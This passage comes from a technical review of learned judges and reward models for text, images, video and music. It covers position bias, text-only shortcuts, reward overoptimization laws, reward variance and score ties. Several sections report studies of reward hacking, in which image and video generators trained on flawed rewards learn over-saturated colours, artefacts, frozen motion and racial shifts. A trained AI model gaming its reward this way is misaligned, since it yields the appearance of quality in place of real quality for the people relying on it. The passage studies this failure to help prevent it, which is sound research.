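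The argument also doesn't apply to failures on JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively correct answer. GPT-4o-mini changed 38% of its verdicts there when the order of the responses was swapped. The pairs were hard for the judge, but the responses were not equally good. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs are less common in tasks such as mathematics and coding.

### What would show that capability is enough

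A better test would give several generations of judges the same pairs of responses, with and without reasoning. It would sort the pairs by how far apart people rate the two responses, and by whether a program or a reference answer can check them. If greater capability is enough to make judges consistent, more capable judges should almost never change their verdict on pairs that people rate far apart, including in medical reviews and other subjects where most judges now do badly. When two responses are equally good, they should declare a tie, or at least not systematically favour the longer response or one they wrote themselves.

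For sets of rules, people would need to label which verdict is correct when a judge contradicts itself. Otherwise a judge could become consistent by being equally lenient in both cases.

Most of these tests compare two responses to the same prompt, so they cannot detect prompt offsets. To find out whether more capable judges are free of these offsets, researchers would have to compare several generations of judges with human ratings across many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made this kind of comparison with two Claude judges, but two are too few to establish a trend.

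## Whether the same failures appear in judges of images, video and sound

Most of the evidence so far comes from judges of text, but developers also use learned judges to score pictures, video clips and songs. Reward models learn shortcuts for the same reasons in every medium. If people preferred the brighter image in most training pairs, a reward model can learn to reward brightness, just as a judge of text can learn to reward length. Judges of images and sound can also fail because they miss what is in the image or recording.

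Weak perception and bias produce different errors. If the only difference between two outputs is a flaw in one of them, a judge that cannot detect the flaw should do about as well as random guessing. A biased judge makes most of its errors in the same direction and can do much worse than guessing.

### Judging answers about an image from the text alone

Multimodal judges take in images or sound as well as text. Some score written answers to questions about an image, and the wording alone often reveals which answer was labelled as better. In the POVID dataset, for example, the rejected answers are correct answers with invented details added. A reward model can learn that answers with irrelevant details are worse without ever using the picture.

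Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured this text-only shortcut. They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on each of three datasets and tested every model on all three. The datasets cover similar tasks, such as describing images and answering questions about them, but their creators built them differently. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on new pairs from the training dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The model trained on POVID got every POVID pair right but did slightly worse than chance on one of the other datasets.

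The researchers then removed the images. The table shows accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A reward model that had never received an image did almost as well as one that always received them. Answer length explains little of this, because the text-only models stayed accurate when the researchers balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. Contrast Instructions exposed a similar failure in text, where reward models made little use of the prompt.

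Li and colleagues tested how much the shortcut matters on unfamiliar data by using the text-only models to sort the pairs from the other datasets. The models with images were 39.5 points less accurate on pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. Some of those pairs may simply be hard, so this gap overstates the effect of the shortcut. Their remedy provides stronger evidence. It trains a text-only model alongside the main one and gives more weight to pairs that the text-only model gets wrong. This raised accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, so the shortcut probably caused a good part of the original drop.

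### Weak perception or unused information

Benchmarks show that multimodal judging is hard, but not why. The best models scored 72% on the 5,211 pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, February 2025). *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu and colleagues, December 2025) has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing them, holding conversations that mix text and images, and reasoning about images. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) reports scores of 70% to 76% for leading models of the time, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and about 64% for the best open models.

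Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, point out that a single score does not distinguish a "blind" judge, which fails to perceive the image, from a "biased" one, which reasons badly about it. In their results, the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right only 21.8% of the time on a benchmark's pairs about hallucination, where a response may describe things that are not in the image. A judge that could not see the image would be right about half the time, so either this model favoured the invented details or the benchmark contains many pairs that fool small models.

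Chen and colleagues then trained a reward model from the same Qwen model without changing the part that processes images, and it was right on 75.2% of these pairs. That part must already have provided much of the visual information needed, unless the reward model learned to spot hallucinations from the wording, which is possible because its training data included pairs from VLFeedback and RLHF-V.

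Reasoning before giving a verdict helps more on some tasks than on others. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a conventional reward model and a reasoning judge on the same data. On Multimodal RewardBench, the reasoning judge was far more accurate on coding (79.6% against 49.3%) and on safety and bias. On questions about images, it scored 86.5% and the conventional model 84.3%. They also found that training on text-only preference pairs improved multimodal judging, so these benchmarks partly test the ability to judge text.

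Kumar and colleagues think that long reasoning can even get in the way. As a model writes more text, it pays less attention to the image, and a judge usually writes its score last. Their judge, MJ1, therefore records what it sees before it evaluates anything:

1. Describe the images in the prompt and in both responses.
2. Break each response into separate claims.
3. Check each claim against the descriptions.
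4. Assess both responses by the criteria for the task.
5. Give each response a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

Prompting an untrained model to follow these steps raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. These gains are small for tests of 500 pairs each, where each accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points. When the researchers replaced the images with blank ones or with images from other examples, accuracy fell to near chance, so the model's judgements depended on the images.

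Kumar and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning. It earned up to 0.2 for following the format, 1 for a correct verdict, and 1 for choosing the same response when the order of the two was swapped. The last reward was meant to reduce position bias, since the model had been choosing the first response about twice as often as the second. After training, MJ1 reached 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, although it uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. The result shows that a small judge can improve a lot, but not how much of the improvement came from looking at the images first.

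*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates errors caused by weak perception from errors caused by relying on the response's text. Its trained judge made fewer errors of both kinds than a baseline of the same size, with a total error rate of 14.3% compared with 23.5%. Cai, Wang and colleagues found in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) that a plausible written explanation can also lead multimodal judges to accept an answer that the image contradicts.

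### Rewards for generated images

Other judges score images that a model has generated from a written prompt. Because the response is an image, a judge can't guess the label from its wording, but judges and people still often disagree. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a Gemini judge and human annotators agreed 70.8% of the time overall on whether an output was correct, and 66.5% for images. Chance agreement was near 50%.

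Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when such scores become a training signal. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro with four different rewards:

| Reward | What it measures | What the trained generator produced |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Human preference | Vivid, over-saturated colours and striking backgrounds |
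| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds the requested objects | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | Whether a multimodal model thinks the image matches the prompt | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both | Steadier improvement, but still over-saturated |

Each generator improved mainly on measures similar to its own reward and got worse on others. All four also produced structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

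To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artefacts. The table shows how many times each reward scored the clean image higher.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
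| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

These rewards fail for different reasons. HPS did little better than guessing, which is consistent with weak perception of artefacts. Aesthetic Score, which predicts how attractive an image is, favoured the flawed image more often than chance, so it has a mild bias towards flawed images. Grounding DINO gave most pairs equal scores, but it was right on 46 of the 59 pairs it scored differently. It checks whether a racket is present, and a bent racket still counts. A rubric that leaves out an important item fails in a similar way.

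The researchers added their own reward, ArtifactReward, which scores an image by the probability that a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers "no" when asked whether the image contains artefacts. They used about 200 example images to improve the wording of the question automatically, without training the model. The comparison favours ArtifactReward because they tuned it for exactly this distinction. Still, an existing 7-billion-parameter model could detect most of the artefacts when the question was worded well, so the other rewards did not fail because of a general limit of machine vision.

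Adding ArtifactReward to the training signal made the images more realistic. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings for the larger version of Janus-Pro, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
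| All three | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training on HPS alone made the images more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt, which is a clear case of reward hacking. On the smaller Janus-Pro, however, HPS alone raised all three ratings. A flawed reward can still improve a weak generator, whose images have more room for improvement. GPT-4o is also a learned judge, so these ratings may have their own biases.

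### Brightness, composition and colour

The over-saturated colours are a style shortcut like those in text. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined them in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, which studies inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of an image. For each prompt, they generated 16 versions, scored them with a reward model, and trained the inpainting model to prefer the highest-scoring version to the lowest. Training with the reward model HPSv2 led to brighter images with busier compositions and more vivid colours than training with another reward model, PickScore. For the inpainting model BrushNet, GPT-4 rated the colours 81.3 after training with HPSv2 and 70.6 with PickScore, but for a second model, FLUX.1 Fill, the ratings were about 1 point apart.

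The researchers traced the difference to the training data. In a sample of 1,000 pairs from HPSv2's dataset, the preferred images scored 4.1 points higher than the rejected ones for colour and 3.6 points higher for composition. In PickScore's dataset, the differences were −0.2 and 0.2. This explains why HPSv2 rewards vivid colours. Yuan and colleagues report that PickScore favours muted ones, which is harder to explain. Balanced training data may have given vividness a negative weight, as can happen with length in the theory of Moya and colleagues.

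Which reward works better depends on the generator. BrushNet already produces vibrant images, so HPSv2 made them too vibrant, while the plainer images of FLUX.1 Fill benefited from it. Yuan and colleagues also ranked the 16 versions under every reward model and averaged the ranks. Opposite biases partly cancelled, and the results fell between those of HPSv2 and PickScore. But averaging does not cancel a bias that most reward models share, and they found that training on the average could still lead to reward hacking.

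### Race and gender in image scores

Image reward models also score pictures of people differently by race and gender. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues showed this in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) by optimising images for a high score and by comparing scores directly.

An image generator starts from random noise, and different noise gives a different image for the same prompt. The researchers kept the generator fixed and changed the noise in small steps to increase

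$$J(\varepsilon) = \lambda\, r(x, y_\varepsilon) + K(\varepsilon)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\varepsilon$ the noise, $y_\varepsilon$ the image the generator makes from them, and $r$ the reward model's score. $K$ is a regularisation term. A positive $\lambda$ raises the score and a negative one lowers it.

Optimising for PickScore made images of people more sexualised, especially images of women. The share of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, even though the prompts described ordinary scenes such as a person holding a cellphone.

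The researchers then tested whether optimisation changes who appears in the image. They found noise that made a neutral prompt such as "A photo of a doctor" produce a person of a particular race and gender, and then optimised for a higher score. With HPS, 89.2% of the images that had shown a non-White person showed a White person afterwards. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. Images that had shown a White person nearly always still did.

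The reward model's preference must explain much of the change, because most of the non-White people remained non-White when the researchers changed the noise to lower the score instead. If changing the noise simply returned the generator to its usual output whatever the reward, the same shift would have appeared in both cases. The exact percentages are less certain, because the researchers identified race with a classifier built on CLIP, which was also one of the reward models they tested.

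The direct comparison, which does not depend on that classifier, used three datasets of matched images that differ mainly in a person's race or gender, though small details such as earrings also vary. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". Another reward model, VQAScore, ranked White people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. For occupations, the gap between the scores for men and women followed the share of women in each job in US labour statistics. The reward models scored men higher for some jobs where most workers are women, but did not score women higher for any job where most workers are men.

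Like the preference for vivid colours, these gaps reflect a learned association between a feature and a high score. Prompt offsets cannot explain them, because all of the gaps arise between images for the same prompt. Weak perception cannot explain them either, because a reward model must detect race or gender, or features that correlate with them, before its scores can depend on them. Best-of-n sampling would favour the higher-scoring groups without any further training.

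### Combining rewards

By October 2026, developers of image generators were combining rewards that fail in different ways. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used four parts:

- A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of two models.
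- A checklist of the content that the prompt requests, which a multimodal judge marks.
- A checklist of unwanted additions, used only when the prompt calls for strict adherence.
- Detectors for two failures that the researchers had seen in earlier training, namely garbled text and photographic realism in images that should look like drawings.

The detectors work as vetoes. Let $z$ be the preference score after normalisation, and let $v$ be 1 if a detector finds a failure and 0 otherwise. Training then uses

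$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

An image with garbled text and a preference score of 1.2 gets 0, while one with a score of −0.5 keeps −0.5. An image gets no bonus for avoiding the failure, so the policy cannot raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors.

The table shows how often two language-model judges preferred images from the trained version of FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, to images from the original.

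| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preferences and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, with unwanted additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Even 5 million votes did not produce a reward that was safe to optimise alone. The preference score kept rising during training while image quality levelled off and then fell. Votes seem to contain too little information about requirements that matter for only a few prompts, such as the presence of every requested object. Using the detectors' verdicts as vetoes had little effect on the overall win rate, but adding them as an ordinary reward instead gave a win rate of only 52.6% with Gemini as the judge.

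People confirmed the improvement in blind comparisons on Arena, where the final model's Elo rating was 69 points above the original's, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons between the two. The researchers found the two failures by inspecting 205 images that had lost to the original model's images, so the vetoes can only stop failures that someone has already noticed.

### Video edits that lose their motion

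Many judges of video seem to miss motion, which single images lack. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) made three altered versions of each edited video. Two held frames for longer, which made the motion jerky, and the third froze the first frame for the whole clip. The table shows how often a judge gave one of the altered versions the highest score. Random choice among the original and its three altered versions would do so 75% of the time.

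| Judge | Altered version scored highest |
|---|---|
| Combined score for appearance and smoothness over time | 97% |
| The same, without smoothness over time | 62% |
| VideoScore | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion quality | 98% |
| VideoReward, match with the text | 22% |

The overall scores of VideoScore and VideoReward are close to random choice, as expected of judges that barely detect the change. The figures of 97% and 98% reflect a real bias towards less motion, because measures of smoothness reward similarity between neighbouring frames and a frozen clip is perfectly smooth. In a study with 25 raters, by contrast, people chose the original over the mildest alteration in 96% of votes.

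The researchers then looked for weak perception inside a reward model by training a simple classifier on its internal representation to tell original videos from altered ones. The classifier was right 96.2% of the time for frozen clips but only 52.9% for either of the jerky versions, so the representation contained little usable information about mild changes in motion. Further training without a new input did not help. This is the clearest case of weak perception among these studies.

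To fix this, they gave the reward model the differences between neighbouring frames as an extra input and trained it to prefer real motion to both reduced and artificial motion. The new model never scored an altered version highest, and it agreed with most raters on 87% of pairs, compared with 32% for the combined score.

The blind spot also affects training. Training a video editor called UniVideo on the combined score reduced motion in its videos by 61%, while training it on the new reward left motion almost unchanged. The effect varies between generators, as training CogVideoX-2b on the same combined score increased motion by 19%. Best-of-n caused no comparable loss, presumably because none of the videos to choose from had so little motion.

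Other video reward models fail on unfamiliar styles. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes work showing that general reward models miss qualities that matter in anime, such as whether a character's appearance stays consistent.

*SoliReward* (2025) also offers a way to address prompt offsets in video. Annotators labeled each video yes or no instead of comparing two, so the researchers could pair a good video for one prompt with a bad video for another. Such pairs help set the level of the scores across prompts.

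### Music and genre

Reward models for music can confuse genre with quality. *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied SongEval's reward model, which predicts human ratings of songs. *TuneJury* (2026) lists this model as one of two leaders on a benchmark for music judges. Nearly half of the roughly 2,400 songs in SongEval's training data are pop, and these have an average rating of 3.50, while the 67 jazz songs average 2.44.

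The researchers tested SongEval on real recordings, with equal numbers from each of ten genres. Pop still scored about 3.5 on average and jazz below 2.5. Recordings that a separate classifier rated as more like pop tended to score higher, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.88 on two collections. People also preferred pop to classical music, but less often than SongEval did (67.5% of comparisons, against 80.7%).

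This is a shortcut like length, but it can also create a prompt offset. If a prompt asks for jazz, all the responses will probably be jazz and lose points. Best-of-n would be unaffected, but pooled selection would fill a training set with pop.

Zhang and colleagues retrained the model with more weight on songs whose ratings it predicted badly and a penalty for unequal errors between genres. Its accuracy in predicting human preferences rose from 68.7% to 71.5%. Genre cannot be the only problem, because the original model was less accurate on pairs from the same genre (66.9%) than on pairs from different genres (71.3%). The genre shortcut is of little use when both songs share a genre, so the model has to rely on other differences in quality.

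The direction of the bias depends on the reward model. The model introduced with *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) tends to score classical, jazz and pop higher than electronic or experimental music. Its scores for musical quality and for matching the prompt also have a correlation of 0.85, so a well-made song that ignores the prompt may still score highly for matching it.

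## Whether good test results predict a useful training signal

Training a policy is expensive, so developers cannot train one with every reward model. They usually test reward models on labelled responses first and train with one that does well. This works only if the test results predict how good the trained policy will be.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

In March 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *RewardBench*, which it described as the first benchmark for reward models. Its 2,985 preference pairs cover chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

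*RewardBench 2* is harder. Each prompt outside the Ties part has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are questions people had asked chatbots that were not in any earlier benchmark. The table shows three leading judges' scores and how the researchers set the labels.

| Part | Prompts | Source of the labels | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1, 8B | LMUnit, 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
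|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Agreement of two language models | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Staying on topic | 495 | Incorrect responses answer an altered prompt | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics and human checks | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote, then human checks | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
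| Ties | 102 | Human checks | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 |
| **Average** | 1,865 | | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

The Skywork model has the highest average in the benchmark's published results. The language-model judges in those results date from 2025, so newer ones may score higher.

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but part of the drop comes from the format, in which the correct response must outscore three incorrect ones instead of one. Suppose a reward model scores the correct response above any given incorrect one 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it scores the correct response above all three only 73% of the time.

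The average gives each part equal weight, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one prompt about staying on topic. This affects comparisons between papers, because *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties part, which does not fit the paper's testing method. Without that part, Gemini 2.5 Pro would average 79.2 and fall behind another Skywork model, based on Qwen3, whose average would rise from 78.4 to 79.5.

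Both benchmarks leave out much of what affects training. Like most tests of judges, they cannot detect prompt offsets. Outside the Ties part, the size of a score gap has no effect on the result. The researchers produced many of the incorrect responses by telling a model to make mistakes or giving it a different prompt, while a reward model in use mostly compares several genuine attempts by the same policy. The benchmark responses also stay fixed, while a policy's responses change as it learns.

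### When the true score starts to fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how reward hacking develops as a policy changes. Human labels for every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy for a smaller model's score, called the proxy, and tracked the gold score.

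To measure how far the policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model:

$$K = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log ratio in the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

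Here $\alpha$ describes the initial benefit of optimisation and $\beta$ how strongly further optimisation reduces that benefit. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score rises throughout.

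Best-of-n moves away from the starting model slowly, because its divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, choosing the best of 16 responses raises the gold score by 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 responses and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. A developer who uses best-of-16 may therefore never see the gold score fall, while a long reinforcement learning run can go well past the peak.

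Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training pairs raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalising this distance had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

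They suggest two main causes. One is noise. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then choosing high scores partly selects for noise:

$$\text{expected true gain} = \text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the true score and the noise have equal variances, a proxy gain of 2 brings a true gain of 1. This noise makes the proxy overstate the gain, but it cannot make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift, such as when longer answers were always better in the training data but stop being better beyond some length.

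The gold reward itself came from a learned model, so the experiment cannot detect any error that the gold model shared with people's labels or with the smaller models.

### What later experiments added

Later studies found the same rise and fall with other judges, including the policies that Liu and colleagues trained with non-reasoning judges. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified theory, the true quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the largest possible gain from $M$ comparisons is

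$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many random draws improves slowly. The best of a thousand draws from a normal distribution is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of a million only about 4.9. The formula also gives a rule for training: the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A policy that moves farther gains nothing more from the data and risks reward hacking.

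They tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, $M$, increased from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, but one in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the score grows slowly than that it follows the square root. Doubling the largest dataset would raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by less than 3%. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy.

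Training a judge to be more accurate can even make it worse for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with two versions of their 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, from before and after the reinforcement learning that made it much more accurate. The trained judge was better for a short run, but its policy's Elo rating from the reference judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy taught by the untrained judge had reached 542. For judges that answered immediately, training helped throughout, and the policies peaked at 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the untrained one.

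A single test accuracy cannot show this dependence on when training stops. Some of the best judges came from partway through their own training, before their accuracy peaked.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Accuracy also leaves out how far apart a reward model scores the responses that a policy actually writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the spread of these scores the reward variance:

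$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

They proved that reinforcement learning is slow when this variance is low, even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average variance.

Suppose a policy writes response $A$ half the time and response $B$ half the time, and almost never writes $C$, which is nonsense. The true order from best to worst is $A$, $B$, $C$. Two reward models each give scores between −1 and 1.

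| | A | B | C | Pair accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 100% | 0.25 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 100% | 0.0025 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each response has an adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes that response more likely. Reinforcement learning changes the logit of response $y$ by

$$\eta\, \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big)$$

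where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar r$ the policy's average score. With $\eta = 1$ and model 1, the average is 0.5. The logit of $A$ rises by 0.25 and that of $B$ falls by 0.25, so the probability of $A$ goes from 50% to 62%. With model 2, the average is 0.95, both changes are 0.025, and the probability reaches only 51%. With small steps, model 2 takes ten times as long to bring it to 90%.

A weaker policy might write $B$ and $C$ half the time each. Model 1 scores these responses 1.0 apart and model 2 scores them 1.9 apart, so this policy learns almost twice as fast with model 2. No ranking of reward models by accuracy can reflect this, because which model is better for training depends on the policy.

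Razin and colleagues tested the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They used ArmoRM as the true reward and trained five reward models on its preferences, varying how many training pairs came from the policy itself. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. All scores were on the same overall scale.

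| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with low variance improved the policy's true score much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned model worked better than the true reward. When training ran longer, the true score levelled off sooner with the learned models and sometimes fell.

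After one pass, the rise in the true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other responses. The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate but slow, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94.

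A second experiment with four public reward models shows why high variance alone is not enough for a useful training signal. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in the scores it assigned, but not the largest rise in the true score. Which reward model raised the true score the most depended on the starting policy.

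The original form of GRPO should remove much of the difference in the worked example, because it rescales the scores for each prompt. But Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also apply to GRPO. High variance may also be just noise if a reward model is oversensitive.

### Moderate accuracy and crowded scores

In an earlier paper, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. They used reward models from different stages of training, whose accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. For all three goals, a moderately accurate reward model led to the best policy. They suggest that policies overfit to the most accurate reward models.

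Reward variance could explain part of this result. The best reward models for relevance and completeness gave more variable rewards during training than the most accurate ones, but the best one for factuality gave less variable rewards. The evidence is also weak because other reward models, which were only 70% to 78% accurate, judged the final policies. Picking the best policy from many combinations of reward model and training step can also favour a moderately accurate model by luck.

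Language-model judges can have the same problem. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a conventional reward model and a language-model judge on the same preferences. The judge was much better at ranking responses, but most of that advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning. The reward was the judge's probability that a response beats a reference answer, so good responses get almost the same reward when the judge is nearly certain that they all beat it.

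Their remedy is to compare the policy's responses with one another and use the number of wins as the reward. Using wins instead of the probability raised the policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2, two tests of chatbot answers. Counting wins guarantees a spread of rewards, but it also creates one when all the responses are equally good.

### Good correlation, poor choices

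When a judge gives several responses the same score, a developer can't use the scores to choose between them. Landesberg (2026) measured the effect of such ties in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 gave scores from 0 to 100 to four responses for each of 5,000 prompts from the comparison website Chatbot Arena. All four responses came from large Llama models, so they were often similar in quality. Landesberg then compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores from an existing dataset.

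Over all responses, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47, which many developers would accept. Within prompts the correlation was 0.27. To see what this means for best-of-4, Landesberg calculated the recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best choice} - \text{random choice}}$$

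Each term is an average reference score. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

The overall correlation is misleading because it combines agreement between prompts with agreement within them:

$$r = r_b \sqrt{B_J B_R} + r_w \sqrt{W_J W_R}$$

Here $r_b$ and $r_w$ are the correlations between and within prompts, and $B$ and $W$ are the shares of variance between and within prompts, for the judge ($J$) and the reference ($R$). The shares within prompts were 26% and 19%, so agreement within prompts contributed $0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}$, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had better responses on average. The *Poolwise* results suggest that this agreement can help with pooled selection, but it does not help with best-of-n.

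Ties made it harder to choose the best response. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge ties all four, choosing one at random gives an expected quality of 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best response.

Landesberg also asked GPT-5 to compare responses directly. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where separate scores had tied but the reference preferred one response, direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time. The judge could therefore detect many differences that its scores did not reflect. These figures are for choosing the better of two responses, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad one. When Landesberg compared every pair among four responses and accounted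 for the number of tokens used, direct comparison did worse than separate scores.

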